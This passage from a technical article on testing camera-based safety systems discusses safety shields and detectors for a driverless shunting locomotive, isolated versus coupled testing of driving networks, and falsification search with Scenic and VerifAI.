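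Compared with a shield that uses the single most likely answer, this shield generally reduced the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far, but the vehicle sometimes got stuck. If the set includes positions on both sides of the centre line, steering left may be unsafe for one position and steering right for another, which can leave no permitted action. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% enlarged the sets and made this much more common. The vehicle completed more runs than with the simpler shield at 95% coverage, but often fewer at the higher settings. Getting stuck matters less for a shunting locomotive, which can usually stop.

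The 95% coverage guarantee applies to each image, not to a whole run. If errors are independent, the chance that all the sets in a 30-image run contain the true state is only 0.95^30, or about 21%. Conformal prediction also assumes that the calibration images are exchangeable with those in operation, which roughly means that they come from the same source. The shield can violate this assumption, because blocking some actions changes where the vehicle goes and therefore which images the camera takes. Scarbro and colleagues leave it to future work to prove that single actions are safe under these conditions and to find a bound for a whole run.

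They prove a bound for a vehicle with perfect perception. If it starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, its probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n. With λ = 0.1, the strictest limit they tested, and 30 steps, the bound is about 96%. The real risk may be far lower, but this formula does not show that.

### Predicting that the detector has missed something

Maps do not show where people are, so the shield cannot check whether the detector has missed a shunter walking across the track. Conformal prediction on a list of signal states does not help either. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a program to estimate from the image whether YOLOv8 has missed a person.

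The program compares YOLOv8's internal values with a description of the same image by DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from unlabelled images. It converts each into a list of 64 numbers, u and v, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

During training, the program learned to give a high score to images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone and a low score to the rest. In use, it rejects images whose score is below a threshold. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that the program rejects 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 found everyone.

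On 2,693 ordinary photographs from COCO, a public image collection, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people. In the images that the program accepted, YOLOv8 found 84.5%. With methods that only look for unusual images, the figure was about 65%, so most of the misses occurred in images that were not unusual. Some of the gain may come from rejecting crowds, since YOLOv8 is more likely to miss at least one person in a group of ten than to miss a person standing alone.

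The gain was much smaller on other kinds of images. Across cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather, average recall rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. In bad weather, the most relevant of these for a railway, recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. These results contradict the paper's conclusion, which gives a figure of 85% for both familiar and new kinds of images.

Like the train-sign checker, the program cannot add a detection. It rejects the whole image and does not show where the person the detector missed is, so the train can respond only by slowing down, stopping or asking a human. With ten images per second, a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean a false alarm about every two seconds, even if the detector made no mistakes. Engineers would probably have to require several rejections in a row before the train responds, which would delay the response to a real miss.

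The program also lacks the main advantage of certified control, because it is a neural network and relies on a second, large one. Nobody can prove it correct the way Jackson's group proved their 32 lines of code, so its decisions need the same kind of testing as the detector's.

### Testing a shield with a learned driver

A shield can also fail because its rule permits something dangerous, even if every input is correct. Vu looked for such weaknesses in his highway experiments, where the formal model's event conditions serve as the shield. SimB ran many simulations to estimate how often runs violated the requirements, and engineers could replay individual runs to see what had gone wrong.

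A learned driver is useful for this because it may reach situations that the author of the rule did not consider. For example, the rule described earlier forbids accelerating with another vehicle less than 40 metres ahead. Suppose both cars can brake at 5 metres per second squared and the rear car reacts after one second. If both travel at 30 metres per second, a gap of 30 metres is enough, so the fixed 40-metre limit is too cautious. If the car ahead travels at only 20 metres per second, the rear car needs a gap equal to its reaction distance plus its braking distance minus that of the car ahead. This is 30 + 90 − 40 = 80 metres, so the limit is far too short.

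Vu also evaluated Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules for calculating safe distances from both vehicles' speeds, and found that it improved safety. Jackson and colleagues explain that these rules are meant to prevent accidents if every road user follows them. The shield therefore cannot prevent every crash caused by a driver who cuts in too closely.

If Vu's shield used a camera and a detector instead of the simulator's exact data, it would calculate a safe distance only to the vehicles the detector found.

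## Hazards that appear only when the parts run together

When tested alone on pasted signs, KI-LOK's checker removed almost every false positive and discarded only 10% to 15% of correct detections. But when Gruteser and colleagues added it to a simulated train that already had the safety shield, the share of safe runs fell from 82.8% to 63.0%.

This is an example of a coupled-run hazard, a violation of a requirement that occurs in coupled runs and that separate tests of the parts do not predict. Many accidents in coupled runs are not coupled-run hazards. If a detector misses 39% of signals in an isolated test and the train then overruns some signals in a coupled run, the isolated test had already shown the risk. Engineers can also combine the results of separate tests, for instance by multiplying miss rates over an approach. Such calculations do not predict coupled-run hazards, usually because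 they ignore some way in which one part affects another.

### Six settings in the shunting yard

Gruteser and colleagues ran their demonstrator 500 times in each of six settings. The shield was off or on, and the checker was off, fully on, or on for everything except stop signals. The exception kept the checker from discarding a correctly detected stop signal. A run was safe if it never reached a situation in which an accident might occur. The table gives the average distance the train travelled safely per run, and its last two columns give totals for all 500 runs.

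| Shield | Checker | Safe runs | Distance | False detections | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 100% | 6.4 | 500 | not given |
| off | on except for stop signals | 100% | 6.1 | 500 | not given |
| off | fully on | 63.2% | 221.2 | 0 | 2,335 |
| on | off | 82.8% | 247.8 | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| on | on except for stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 | 20,993 | 8,929 |
| on | fully on | 63.0% | 216.8 | 0 | 2,094 |

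The trains with a perfect safety record hardly moved. With no shield and no checker, YOLOv8 soon detected a stop signal that was not there, and the controller stopped the train. A run ends when the train can go no further, so each run ended at its first false detection, giving exactly 500 false detections in 500 runs. The train never reached a place where it could have detected a signal correctly. Using the checker for everything except stop signals made no difference, because the false detections were of stop signals.

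Testing a detector in isolation gives little warning of how often its errors will end a run. Suppose a detector reports a phantom stop signal in 2% of pictures of empty track, which would look like a good result. If one phantom ends the run and the errors are independent, a run with 100 such pictures succeeds with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%.

The false positives also hid the false negatives, because a train that halts after six units never reaches a signal it could miss. With the checker fully on, the false positives disappeared and the train travelled 221.2 units on average, but 36.8% of runs became dangerous. The runs without the checker were too short to show what the train would do at a real signal, so comparing the first and third rows does not show that the checker made a safe train unsafe.

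Among the settings in which the train made progress, the shield alone was the safest and also took the train furthest. It ignored phantoms on empty track, so they no longer stopped the train. YOLOv8 still produced them, and only about 31% of its detections in these runs were correct, compared with 79% to 88% in Roßbach and Leuschel's isolated test. The different mix of images probably explains much of the gap. The isolated test had about three signs for every two images, whereas most of a journey through the yard shows track without a signal, where any detection is false.

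The checker also performed much worse than its isolated test suggested. With the shield on, the controller received about 7.4 correct detections per 100 units of distance without the checker and 1.9 with it. That is a drop of almost three-quarters, compared with 10% to 15% in the isolated test. The figures with and without the checker are only roughly comparable, because the trains did not spend the same number of cycles near signals, but Gruteser and colleagues confirm that the checker rejected unexpectedly many correct stop signals. The isolated test used pasted signs that were never tilted, while the coupled runs used stills from videos of a real track.

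### Why two safeguards were less safe than one

The fall from 82.8% to 63.0% is about seven times the standard error of the difference, so chance does not explain it. Gruteser and colleagues replayed the dangerous runs in ProB and found the cause. The detector correctly reported a permission signal, but the signal then returned to stop and the new aspect never reached the controller.

Here is such a run with invented positions. The signal stands at 40 and the train moves 2 units at a time.

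| Cycle | Train at | Signal | YOLOv8 | Checker | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | go | reports Sh1 | accepts | signal returns to stop |
| 2 | 35 | stop | reports Sh0 | rejects | train moves to 37 |
| 3 | 37 | stop | finds nothing | has nothing to inspect | train moves to 39 |
| 4 | 39 | stop | reports Sh0 | rejects | train moves to 41, past the signal |

The shield was not triggered from cycle 1 on because the detector had found the signal in that cycle. The controller still had Sh1 stored and let the train continue. YOLOv8 correctly reported the stop signal in two of the last three cycles, and the train would have stopped if the checker had accepted either report.

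KI-LOK's train keeps taking pictures, unlike the toy machine, which read its signal only once. A perfect detector would therefore correct the record in the next cycle. That is why the group could verify the steering assuming perfect perception and still see this failure with the real detector.

The expectation that two safeguards are better than one rests on an argument that sounds reasonable:

1. The checker removes false detections.
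2. The shield stops the train at a known signal that the detector has not found.
3. The checker's only harmful side effect is that it turns some correct detections into misses.
4. The shield catches those misses.
5. Therefore the checker and the shield together are at least as safe as the shield alone.

The first three premises hold in this experiment. With the checker fully on, no false detection reached the controller. The shield stopped trains at signals the detector had not yet found, and a false rejection has the same effect as a miss. The fourth premise is false because the shield catches a miss only if the controller has no earlier detection of the same signal. After a correct detection of Sh1, the shield does not react to later misses, however many there are.

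The short form of the argument, "each safeguard removes errors", leaves out the third premise and so hides the need for the fourth. It also counts one benefit twice, because the shield already ignored phantom signals on empty track. Removing them with the checker therefore gained little, while the checker's false rejections created a new danger.

The effect of the false rejections depends on how many pictures the train takes after the signal returns to stop. Suppose it takes three, YOLOv8 finds the signal in 80% of pictures, and all errors are independent. Without a checker, the train misses the change with a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the checker accepts 85% of correct detections, as the isolated test suggested, the controller receives the signal in 68% of pictures, and the probability of a miss rises to 0.32³, or about 3%. If the checker accepts only 25% of correct detections, the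 probability is 0.8³, or 51%. An engineer relying on the isolated test would expect only a small loss of safety in a rare situation.

When Gruteser and colleagues exempted stop signals from the checker, the share of safe runs rose from 63.0% to 80.4%, which is within chance variation of the 82.8% without any checker. This supports the explanation that the checker made runs less safe mainly by falsely rejecting stop signals.

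The exemption did no better than having no checker at all, apparently because YOLOv8 rarely misread a stop signal as Sh1, an error the checker could still have caught. The number of false detections did not fall when the checker inspected only permission signals, so nearly all of them must have been false stop signals. The remaining dangerous runs were probably due mainly to YOLOv8's own misses, and Gruteser and colleagues also name false negatives as a reason the danger remained high.

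A stricter shield could require a recent detection instead of accepting any earlier one. For example, it could block movement near a known signal unless the controller had received a permission signal in one of the last three pictures. The train in the table would then have stopped before the signal. But if only 20% of pictures produce an accepted detection, about half of all sets of three pictures contain none, so the shield would often hold the train at a signal that permits it to pass. The rule would be practical only with a better checker or detector.

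Despite this result, checkers may still be useful alongside shields, because the shield's map always matched the yard in the simulation. If the map were outdated and still showed a removed signal, the shield would accept a phantom Sh1 at that position, and the checker could reject it.

### When an object leaves the sensors' view

The shunting hazard involved wrong outputs from the detector or the checker. A coupled run can also be dangerous when perception is perfect. In a joint article, the simulation-tool company dSPACE and engineers from the railway Deutsche Bahn describe an example from a project they worked on together.

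Deutsche Bahn supplied a simplified version of a driverless-train program that decides how to respond to objects near the track. dSPACE connected it to a simulated train with simulated sensors. The sensors used the simulator's own data to report every object within a cone-shaped field of view, and the setup included no neural network.

In one test, a deer crossed the track. The program sounded the horn, switched on a warning light and triggered the emergency brake, and the train resumed normal operation once the deer had left. In a second test, with a car on a level crossing, the train also stopped in time. But the engineers noticed that the program returned to normal operation whenever a dangerous object disappeared from the sensors' view, even if it was still on the track. The program did not take into account where the object had been or how it was moving relative to the train.

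The train's own movement can take an obstacle out of the sensor's field of view. If the field of view extends 20 degrees to either side and a deer stands 1 metre to the side of the sensor's line of sight, the deer leaves the view when the train is 1/tan 20°, or about 2.7 metres, away. If the train is still braking at that point, the program receives an empty list of objects and lets the train return to normal driving just before it reaches the deer.

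Separate tests would find nothing wrong with either part. The sensors correctly list every object in their field of view, and the program correctly resumes driving when the list is empty. But an empty list can mean either that the track is clear or that an object is too close or too far to the side for the sensors to detect. The toy machine's "nothing" reading was ambiguous in the same way.

According to dSPACE, the engineers had to reconsider the sensors' position and the control strategy. A wider field of view shrinks the blind area, and a program that stores detected objects can keep the brakes on until there is evidence that the deer has moved away. The account is a vendor's success story and gives no failure rates, but it describes the fault precisely enough to show that a better detector would not have fixed it.

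### Small errors that accumulate

A coupled run can fail even though no single output is far wrong. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that steers a car from camera images. Its steering angle was never more than 1 degree off in an isolated test, but when it steered a simulated car on the same road, the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane.

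A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If a car travels at speed v in a direction that is wrong by a constant angle δ, its sideways drift after t seconds is

drift = v · t · sin δ

At 30 kilometres per hour and with δ at 1 degree, the car drifts about 15 centimetres per second and reaches 1.5 metres after roughly ten seconds. The car would reach that distance sooner with a constant steering error, because it would keep turning and δ would grow.

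The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. A network that steers 1 degree too far left in one image and 1 degree too far right in the next has a mean absolute error of 1 degree, and so does a network that always steers 1 degree too far left. The first car stays near the centre, while the second leaves the lane unless the network corrects the drift. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) reported that two networks with the same prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove, and this is one way that can happen.

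The demonstrator places every detection at a fixed distance ahead of the shunting locomotive. The recorded position of a signal can therefore drift forwards and end up beyond the real signal, even when YOLOv8 reports the right class every time.

### Actions that lead to unfamiliar views

As the car drifts, the network that steers it also receives different images. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) explains that a steering command that turns the car soon turns the camera by the same angle. A wrong command therefore changes the next input, which may be harder for the network and cause a larger error.

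A recording made by a careful human driver contains few such images, because the driver stays near the middle of the lane. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, explains that an isolated test scores a driving program in the states the expert reached, while a coupled run scores it in the states its own actions produce. The isolated test therefore cannot show whether the program can recover from a mistake, a limitation that *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also points out.

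Adding some of the missing images to the isolated test helps. Codevilla and colleagues found that the choice of test images strongly affects how well prediction error matches driving quality. According to Ul Haq and colleagues' summary of that work, one way to improve the match was to include images from two cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right, which resemble the view from a car that has turned away from the road.

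A train has fewer ways to reach an unfamiliar view, but its speed and stopping point still depend on the detector. If a late detection makes the train stop 3 metres from a signal, the camera may see the signal from a steep angle or only in part. Videos from trains that stopped at the usual distance would not include this view. The detector may then miss the signal's change to go or its later return to stop.

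### How often isolated and coupled tests disagree

These examples show that some hazards appear only when the parts run together, but not how common such hazards are. Ul Haq and colleagues tried to measure this with Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, three networks from a public competition to predict steering angles. All three were trained on 33,808 frames of real video. The group tested them in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, in 90 scenarios that varied the road, weather and traffic. The scenarios covered every pair of values of 32 attributes, such as snow and a curved road.

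In the isolated test, the simulator drove the car and recorded the images, and the researchers compared each network's steering angles with the simulator's. They considered the result acceptable if the mean absolute error was below 2.5 degrees. In the coupled run, the network steered, and they considered the result acceptable if the car stayed within about 1 metre of the lane's centre. The two limits correspond roughly, because a constant error of 2.5 degrees at 30 kilometres per hour produces a drift of 1 metre in 2.7 seconds.

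| Network | Both acceptable | Only isolated test acceptable | Only coupled run acceptable | Neither acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The isolated and coupled tests disagreed in about 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. Of the 224 coupled runs that failed, 150 had an acceptable result in the isolated test. Only two cases failed the isolated test but were acceptable in the coupled run. Both were close to the limits, and Ul Haq and colleagues attribute them to short roads that ended before the car had drifted far enough to fail. The 2019 version of the study, with two networks and 50 scenarios, found disagreement in 44% and 34% of scenarios and no case in which only the coupled run was acceptable.

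These numbers depend on the limits the researchers chose. A stricter limit for the isolated test would flag more failures, though Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving it to 1.25 degrees still leaves many disagreements. The networks also failed 83% of the coupled runs, partly because the simulator included rain, snow and fog, while the real test video was entirely sunny. When a network fails that often, there are many failures for an isolated test to miss. The study is good evidence that average error can hide failures, but a better network could have a very different rate of disagreement.

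### A replication with a different result

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the comparison and found much better agreement. They had three objections to the 2019 study, two about the comparison of isolated and coupled tests and one about how the study matched real and simulated images.

One objection is that the simulator's autopilot and the network follow different paths through the same scenario. The images the network receives just before the car leaves the road may never occur on the autopilot's path, so the autopilot's steering angles are not a reliable reference for them.

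They also objected to averaging the error over the whole scenario. Suppose a network is wrong by 1 degree for 57 seconds and by 10 degrees for the 3 seconds before the car leaves the road. Its average error is 1.45 degrees, which is under the limit of 2.5, even though the error just before the failure is four times the limit.

Stocco and colleagues used a small radio-controlled car on an 11-metre track and a simulated copy of both. They trained new versions of Autumn and Chauffeur to drive the track without failures, then caused failures by adding effects such as fog or noise to the camera images. For each network in each environment, they compared 18 failed runs with 18 successful ones. In the failed runs, they looked only at the last 3 seconds before the car left the road. They took the correct steering angle for each image the network received from the most similar training image.

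In simulation, the image errors and the driving results agreed in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. On the physical car, they agreed in 83% of cases for Autumn and 86% for Chauffeur. Most of the disagreements on the physical car were false alarms, in which the network steered differently from the human driver but still drove safely. For example, it sometimes began to turn left a few frames before the human did.

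When the group went back to averaging over whole runs, the missed failures returned. The paper's table lists 11 missed failures out of 18 for Autumn and 9 out of 18 for Chauffeur, though these counts do not match the percentages in the text. Averaging therefore seems to explain much of the original disagreement.

But engineers could not run the new method instead of a coupled test, because it needs a coupled run to find out when the car left the road and which images the camera took beforehand. Stocco and colleagues show that large errors usually occur shortly before a failure and are visible if one knows which images to check. They do not show that a test on independently recorded images would have found the failures. Fog and noise in the camera image are also likely to cause large errors immediately, so the resulting failures may be easier to see in single images than a slow drift on a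 clear day.

### Evidence from complete driving systems

A steering network controls the car directly, but a detector's output first passes through a tracker, a planner or a controller, which may correct or worsen the detector's errors. Schreier, Renz and colleagues tested 16 lidar-based detectors in an otherwise identical driving system, running each on 36 routes in CARLA (*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, 2023). They then calculated the correlation between detection scores and driving results, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relation and 0 none.

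Average precision, the usual score for detectors, had a correlation of 0.805 with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. A detection score designed for driving reached 0.852. Both had a correlation of about 0.90, in absolute value, with the number of collisions, and a version of average precision that gives more weight to nearby objects reached 0.955. Scores based on how much detection errors changed the planned path predicted collisions less accurately.

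This is the best evidence that isolated detection scores can be useful, but three features of the study limit how far it applies to trains. The researchers calculated the detection scores on data recorded during the coupled runs, so the detectors had already been tested on the views that their own errors produced. Every system used the same planner. The driving system also got the state of traffic lights directly from the simulator, so the study did not test the task most similar to reading a shunting signal.

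Later results for complete driving programs are mixed. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) used longer routes in more varied simulated towns than earlier studies had, and found an even weaker relation between isolated and coupled results. They improved the correlation by over 13% by giving more weight to images on which the network was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by running the network several times on the same image, with random parts of the network switched off, and calculating how much its answers varied.

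*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the published scores of eight driving programs on NAVSIM, which tests short plans on recorded data, and Bench2Drive, which lets the programs drive in simulation. The overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.90, which is about what eight programs would produce if each ranked one place differently on the two tests. NAVSIM's collision score alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with Bench2Drive's driving score. Programs that gave up progress for safety did well on NAVSIM but lost points on Bench2Drive for driving slowly or running out of time. KI-LOK's parked train is an extreme case of this tradeoff.

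A high correlation between isolated scores and driving performance means that systems with better scores tend to drive better on average, but serious hazards can still appear when the parts run together. The shunting engineers needed to know what happens when a particular signal returns to stop after the train has detected it, which the correlation does not show. If every detector shares a controller with the same fault, better detectors may still have fewer accidents, and the correlation will be high even though every system has the fault.

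Isolated tests would save more work if engineers knew in advance when to trust them. To find out when they can, Ul Haq and colleagues ran over 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours, and used a program to derive rules from the results. One rule for Chauffeur predicted that the two tests would agree on straight roads with pavement beside them. It was right 71% of the time, and no other rule that predicted agreement did better. The rules differed between the three networks, so a rule found for one would not help with another.

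They propose one exception, for systems without feedback. If a network only warns a driver and does not control the car, its errors do not directly change the next image, so an isolated test should be enough. The same would apply to a locomotive's detector that displays the signal to a human driver, as long as the driver does not come to rely on the display.

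## Searching for runs that violate a requirement

Gruteser and colleagues found the hazard at the returning signal because it was common enough to appear in 500 random runs. If it had occurred in one run in 10,000, they would have had a 95% chance of missing it.

Falsification is the search for a run that violates a requirement, such as one in which a train passes a stop signal. One such run is enough to show that the violation can happen, so engineers may choose conditions as unfavourable to the train as they like. Estimating how often it happens requires random runs under realistic conditions. If a falsification search makes 200 runs and 150 of them violate the requirement, 75% is not an estimate of the train's failure rate, because the search steered towards failures.

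Random runs can both find counterexamples and estimate a failure rate. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, connected TaxiNet to the flight simulator X-Plane and made over 4,000 random runs of 30 seconds each. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centre line and had to get within 1.5 metres of it in 10 seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Every failed run is a counterexample, but the estimated rates apply only to the mix of conditions the group chose, in which every time between 6 am and 6 pm was equally likely and it rained in a third of the runs.

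### Minimising the robustness value

A search can use the robustness value to tell whether it is getting closer to a failure. If s stands for the settings of a run and φ for the requirement, falsification is the problem

minimise ρ(φ, run(s)) over all permitted settings s

and the search can stop as soon as the value falls below zero.

Suppose the train stops 9 metres before the signal when the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, 6 metres before it at 25 degrees and 2 metres before it at 15 degrees. An oracle that returns only pass or fail would report three passes. The distances show that the margin shrinks as the sun gets lower, so a search that uses them could try a lower sun next.

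For a system without a camera, s may be just a starting speed and distance. A camera adds the enormous number of possible pictures calculated earlier, almost all of which are noise that no camera would record. Programs can also search for tiny pixel changes that fool a network, but Fremont and colleagues stress that the failures they look for, such as those caused by light or weather, could easily occur in the real world.

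Dreossi and colleagues therefore search over scenes and use a program to draw each one. They describe a picture of a car on a desert road by three numbers between 0 and 1, for the car's sideways position, its distance and the picture's brightness. The point (0, 0, 0) gives a dark picture with the car close and on the left, and (1, 1, 1) gives a bright picture with the car far away and on the right. The drawing program does the same job as the simulator function g in CAMUS.

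This makes the space small enough to search but still too large to cover completely. Fremont and colleagues varied six settings, including cloud type, which had six options. A grid with ten values for each of the other five would need 600,000 runs, which would take 208 days if each 30-second run were simulated in real time.

### The region of uncertainty

Many detector errors are harmless, so a search that looks for errors everywhere wastes most of its effort. The algorithm of Dreossi and colleagues first works out where an error could matter:

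1. Replace the detector with an imaginary one that is always right. Simulate the system from many starting conditions and record which are safe.
2. Do the same with a detector that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starting conditions that are safe in step 1 and unsafe in step 2. These form the region of uncertainty.
4. Generate pictures of scenes that belong to this region, run the real network on them, and collect the ones it misclassifies.
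5. Run the whole system with the real network on those scenes. A negative robustness value means that the search has found a counterexample.
6. If there is none, update the region and repeat until a counterexample turns up or the time runs out.

In the paper's notation, U⁺ is the set of safe starting conditions with the perfect detector and U⁻ the set with the always-wrong one, so the region is U⁺ \ U⁻. Starting conditions outside U⁺ are already counterexamples, because the system fails from them even with perfect perception. The method saves work because steps 1 and 2 need no pictures and step 4 needs no simulated driving.

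For step 4, the group builds a simple map of where the network fails. A program runs the network on a set of scenes, interpolates between the results, and compares the interpolated results with the network's actual outputs on new scenes. It adds scenes until the two differ rarely enough. This loop is not guaranteed to end, though the group reports that it always did.

The algorithm assumes that a detector that is sometimes wrong is no more dangerous than one that is always wrong. This assumption fails for some systems, including KI-LOK's shield. If "always wrong" means that the detector never finds the signal, the shield stops the train, so the train is safe with either that detector or a perfect one. The starting condition therefore lies outside the region of uncertainty. Yet a run from that starting condition becomes dangerous if the detector correctly reads a permission signal and then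 misses its return to stop. Engineers could add a third imaginary detector that is right at first and wrong afterwards.

### The braking study

Dreossi and colleagues applied the algorithm to a simulated emergency braking system with a stationary car ahead. The starting speed was between 0 and 40 mph, and the starting distance was between 0 and 60 metres. The requirement was that the distance always stays above zero. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system depends on a camera and an image classifier to detect obstacles, so only starting distances of at least 30 metres can belong to the region of uncertainty.

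The classifier was AlexNet. The map from step 4 showed that in dark pictures it tended to miss a car in the middle of the road, between its two lanes. The group combined such pictures with starting conditions from the region and ran the whole system:

| Speed (mph) | Distance (m) | Scene | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | car in the middle, missed | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | car in the middle, missed | −23.86 |
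| 27 | 45 | car moved to the right, detected | +9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | car in the middle, missed | −24.38 |
| 31 | 56 | car moved to the left, detected | +12.41 |
| 28 | 50 | misclassified | +9.93 |
| 25 | 45 | misclassified | +7.67 |
| 24 | 35 | misclassified | +7.40 |

The pairs at 27 and 31 mph are the most informative. The two runs in each pair have the same speed, distance and brightness and differ only in the car's sideways position, but only one ends in a collision. This links the collision to the classifier's error. The classifier also erred in the last three rows, but the car stopped in time.

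It would be hard to guess in advance which errors are harmless, so engineers have to run each candidate. The car at 24 mph and 35 metres stops, while the one at 25 mph and 40 metres crashes. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the second car needs only about 9% more room than the first, and it has 14% more. The paper doesn't explain why it crashes.

The values in the table also jump, with none between −23.86 and +7.40, because the classifier either warns the system or does not. A search that follows falling values, as in the example with the sun, may find no sign that such a jump is near. This is another reason to examine the classifier separately in step 4.

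A second classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car in one scene but classified the neighbouring scenes correctly. The distance setting in that scene was 0.0244 (4.88 metres). The system does not use the camera at that range, so the error did not affect the outcome. Even with perfect perception, the car under test violates the requirement from that distance at any speed from 4 to 40 mph.

In a second study, the group used a driving simulator whose camera supplies a sequence of images, and trained a small network to detect cows on the road. The network classified 95% of the validation images correctly. The search moved the cow by up to 4 metres, rotated it and changed the amount of red in the image. It found a cluster of misclassified scenes and an isolated one. In most simulations with such scenes, the car hit the cow.

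The networks date from 2017 or earlier, so the specific scenes that fooled them are now only of historical interest. Engineers still search over scenes and judge an error by what the whole system does as a result.

### Scenic and VerifAI

To search over scenes, engineers need a way to write down which scenes are possible. Scenic is a programming language for this. Its first version, in *Scenic* (2018), described still scenes, and the journal version, *Scenic* (2020), added how the objects in them behave over time. A Scenic program describes a probability distribution, so running it repeatedly gives different scenes that all fit the description. Here is one for the shunting yard, with invented object types:

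```
param START = VerifaiRange(40, 120)     # metres to the signal
param SUN = VerifaiRange(5, 60)         # degrees above the horizon
wagonColour = Uniform('grey', 'brown', 'orange')

ego = new Locomotive at 0 @ 0
signal = new StopSignal at 2 @ globalParameters.START
wagon = new Wagon at Range(4, 8) @ (globalParameters.START + 10),
    with colour wagonColour
require ego can see signal
```

The last line is a hard constraint, so Scenic discards any scene that breaks it. To write this line, the author must decide what "visible" means, the question raised earlier, though here the constraint covers only the start of the run. Scenic picks the wagon's colour and sideways position at random, while an outside search program chooses the two values marked *VerifaiRange*. Fremont and colleagues added this option to the language. Before that, a program's distribution was fixed and could not change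 in response to earlier results.

VerifAI is the toolkit that runs the search. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, describe a loop with these steps:

1. A sampler chooses the settings.
2. A simulator runs the whole system with those settings and returns the trace.
3. A monitor computes the robustness value.
4. VerifAI records any counterexample in an error table, with one column per setting.
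5. The sampler may use the value to choose the next settings.

VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box, only sending it settings and receiving traces, so the detector can be any program that runs.

In one simulation, a test car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down car. A network based on SqueezeDet estimated the distance to the cones, and the test car began to change lanes when this estimate fell below 15 metres. The search varied the positions of all objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the test car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network did not detect the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the test car changed lanes too late and crashed.

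### What each sampler assumes

Samplers differ in how they choose the next settings, and each works well only if the failures are distributed in a certain way.

| Sampler | Uses earlier results? | Works well if |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | no | failures fill a fair share of the space |
| Halton or lattice | no | there are few settings and failures are not confined to tiny spots |
| Bayesian optimisation | yes | similar settings give similar robustness values |
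| Cross-entropy | yes | failures lie close together |

**Uniform random sampling** makes the fewest assumptions, but it becomes slow when failures depend on many settings. If a detector fails only when each of three settings is in a particular tenth of its range, the failures fill a thousandth of the space, and a random search needs 1,000 runs on average to find one. With six such settings, it needs a million.

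Random points also leave gaps and form clumps, whereas a low-discrepancy sequence, such as a Halton sequence, spreads its points more evenly. The i-th point of a Halton sequence is found by writing i in a prime base, reversing its digits and putting them after "0.". In base 2, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 10, 11 and 100, which become 0.1, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.001, or 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. Each new point falls into a gap left by the earlier ones. A second setting uses base 3, a third base 5, and so on. The search can stop at any time and still have covered the range fairly evenly, while a grid does so only once it is complete. Lattice sequences get similar coverage from multiples of irrational numbers.

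Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical estimate of the robustness value across the whole space and updates it after every run. It then picks settings where the estimate is low or very uncertain. This can save many runs when each one takes a lot of computation, but the estimate usually assumes that the value changes gradually. In the braking study, moving the car sideways changed the value from −23.86 to +9.09. If the value jumps abruptly between those two positions, a smooth estimate will be wrong near the jump.

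Cross-entropy sampling starts with a distribution over the settings, draws a batch, and shifts the distribution towards the runs with the lowest values. Engineers who suspect that low sun causes failures can write a Scenic program whose starting distribution favours it. After several rounds, the sampler produces many failures of the same kind. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues recommend such samplers for collecting similar counterexamples, and samplers that ignore earlier results for collecting varied counterexamples. Similar failures are useful for retraining a network, as in the later repair of TaxiNet, but a sampler that has concentrated on low sun may never sample fog.

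Engineers searching for violations of several requirements at once must also choose how to compare them, because a single minimum over values in metres and seconds depends on the units. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) lets engineers rank the requirements and introduces a sampler based on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide coins between slot machines that have paid well and ones barely tried. According to *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021), the sampler's reward favours scenes that do badly on several requirements, taking their priority into account.

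### Falsifiers in 2025 and 2026

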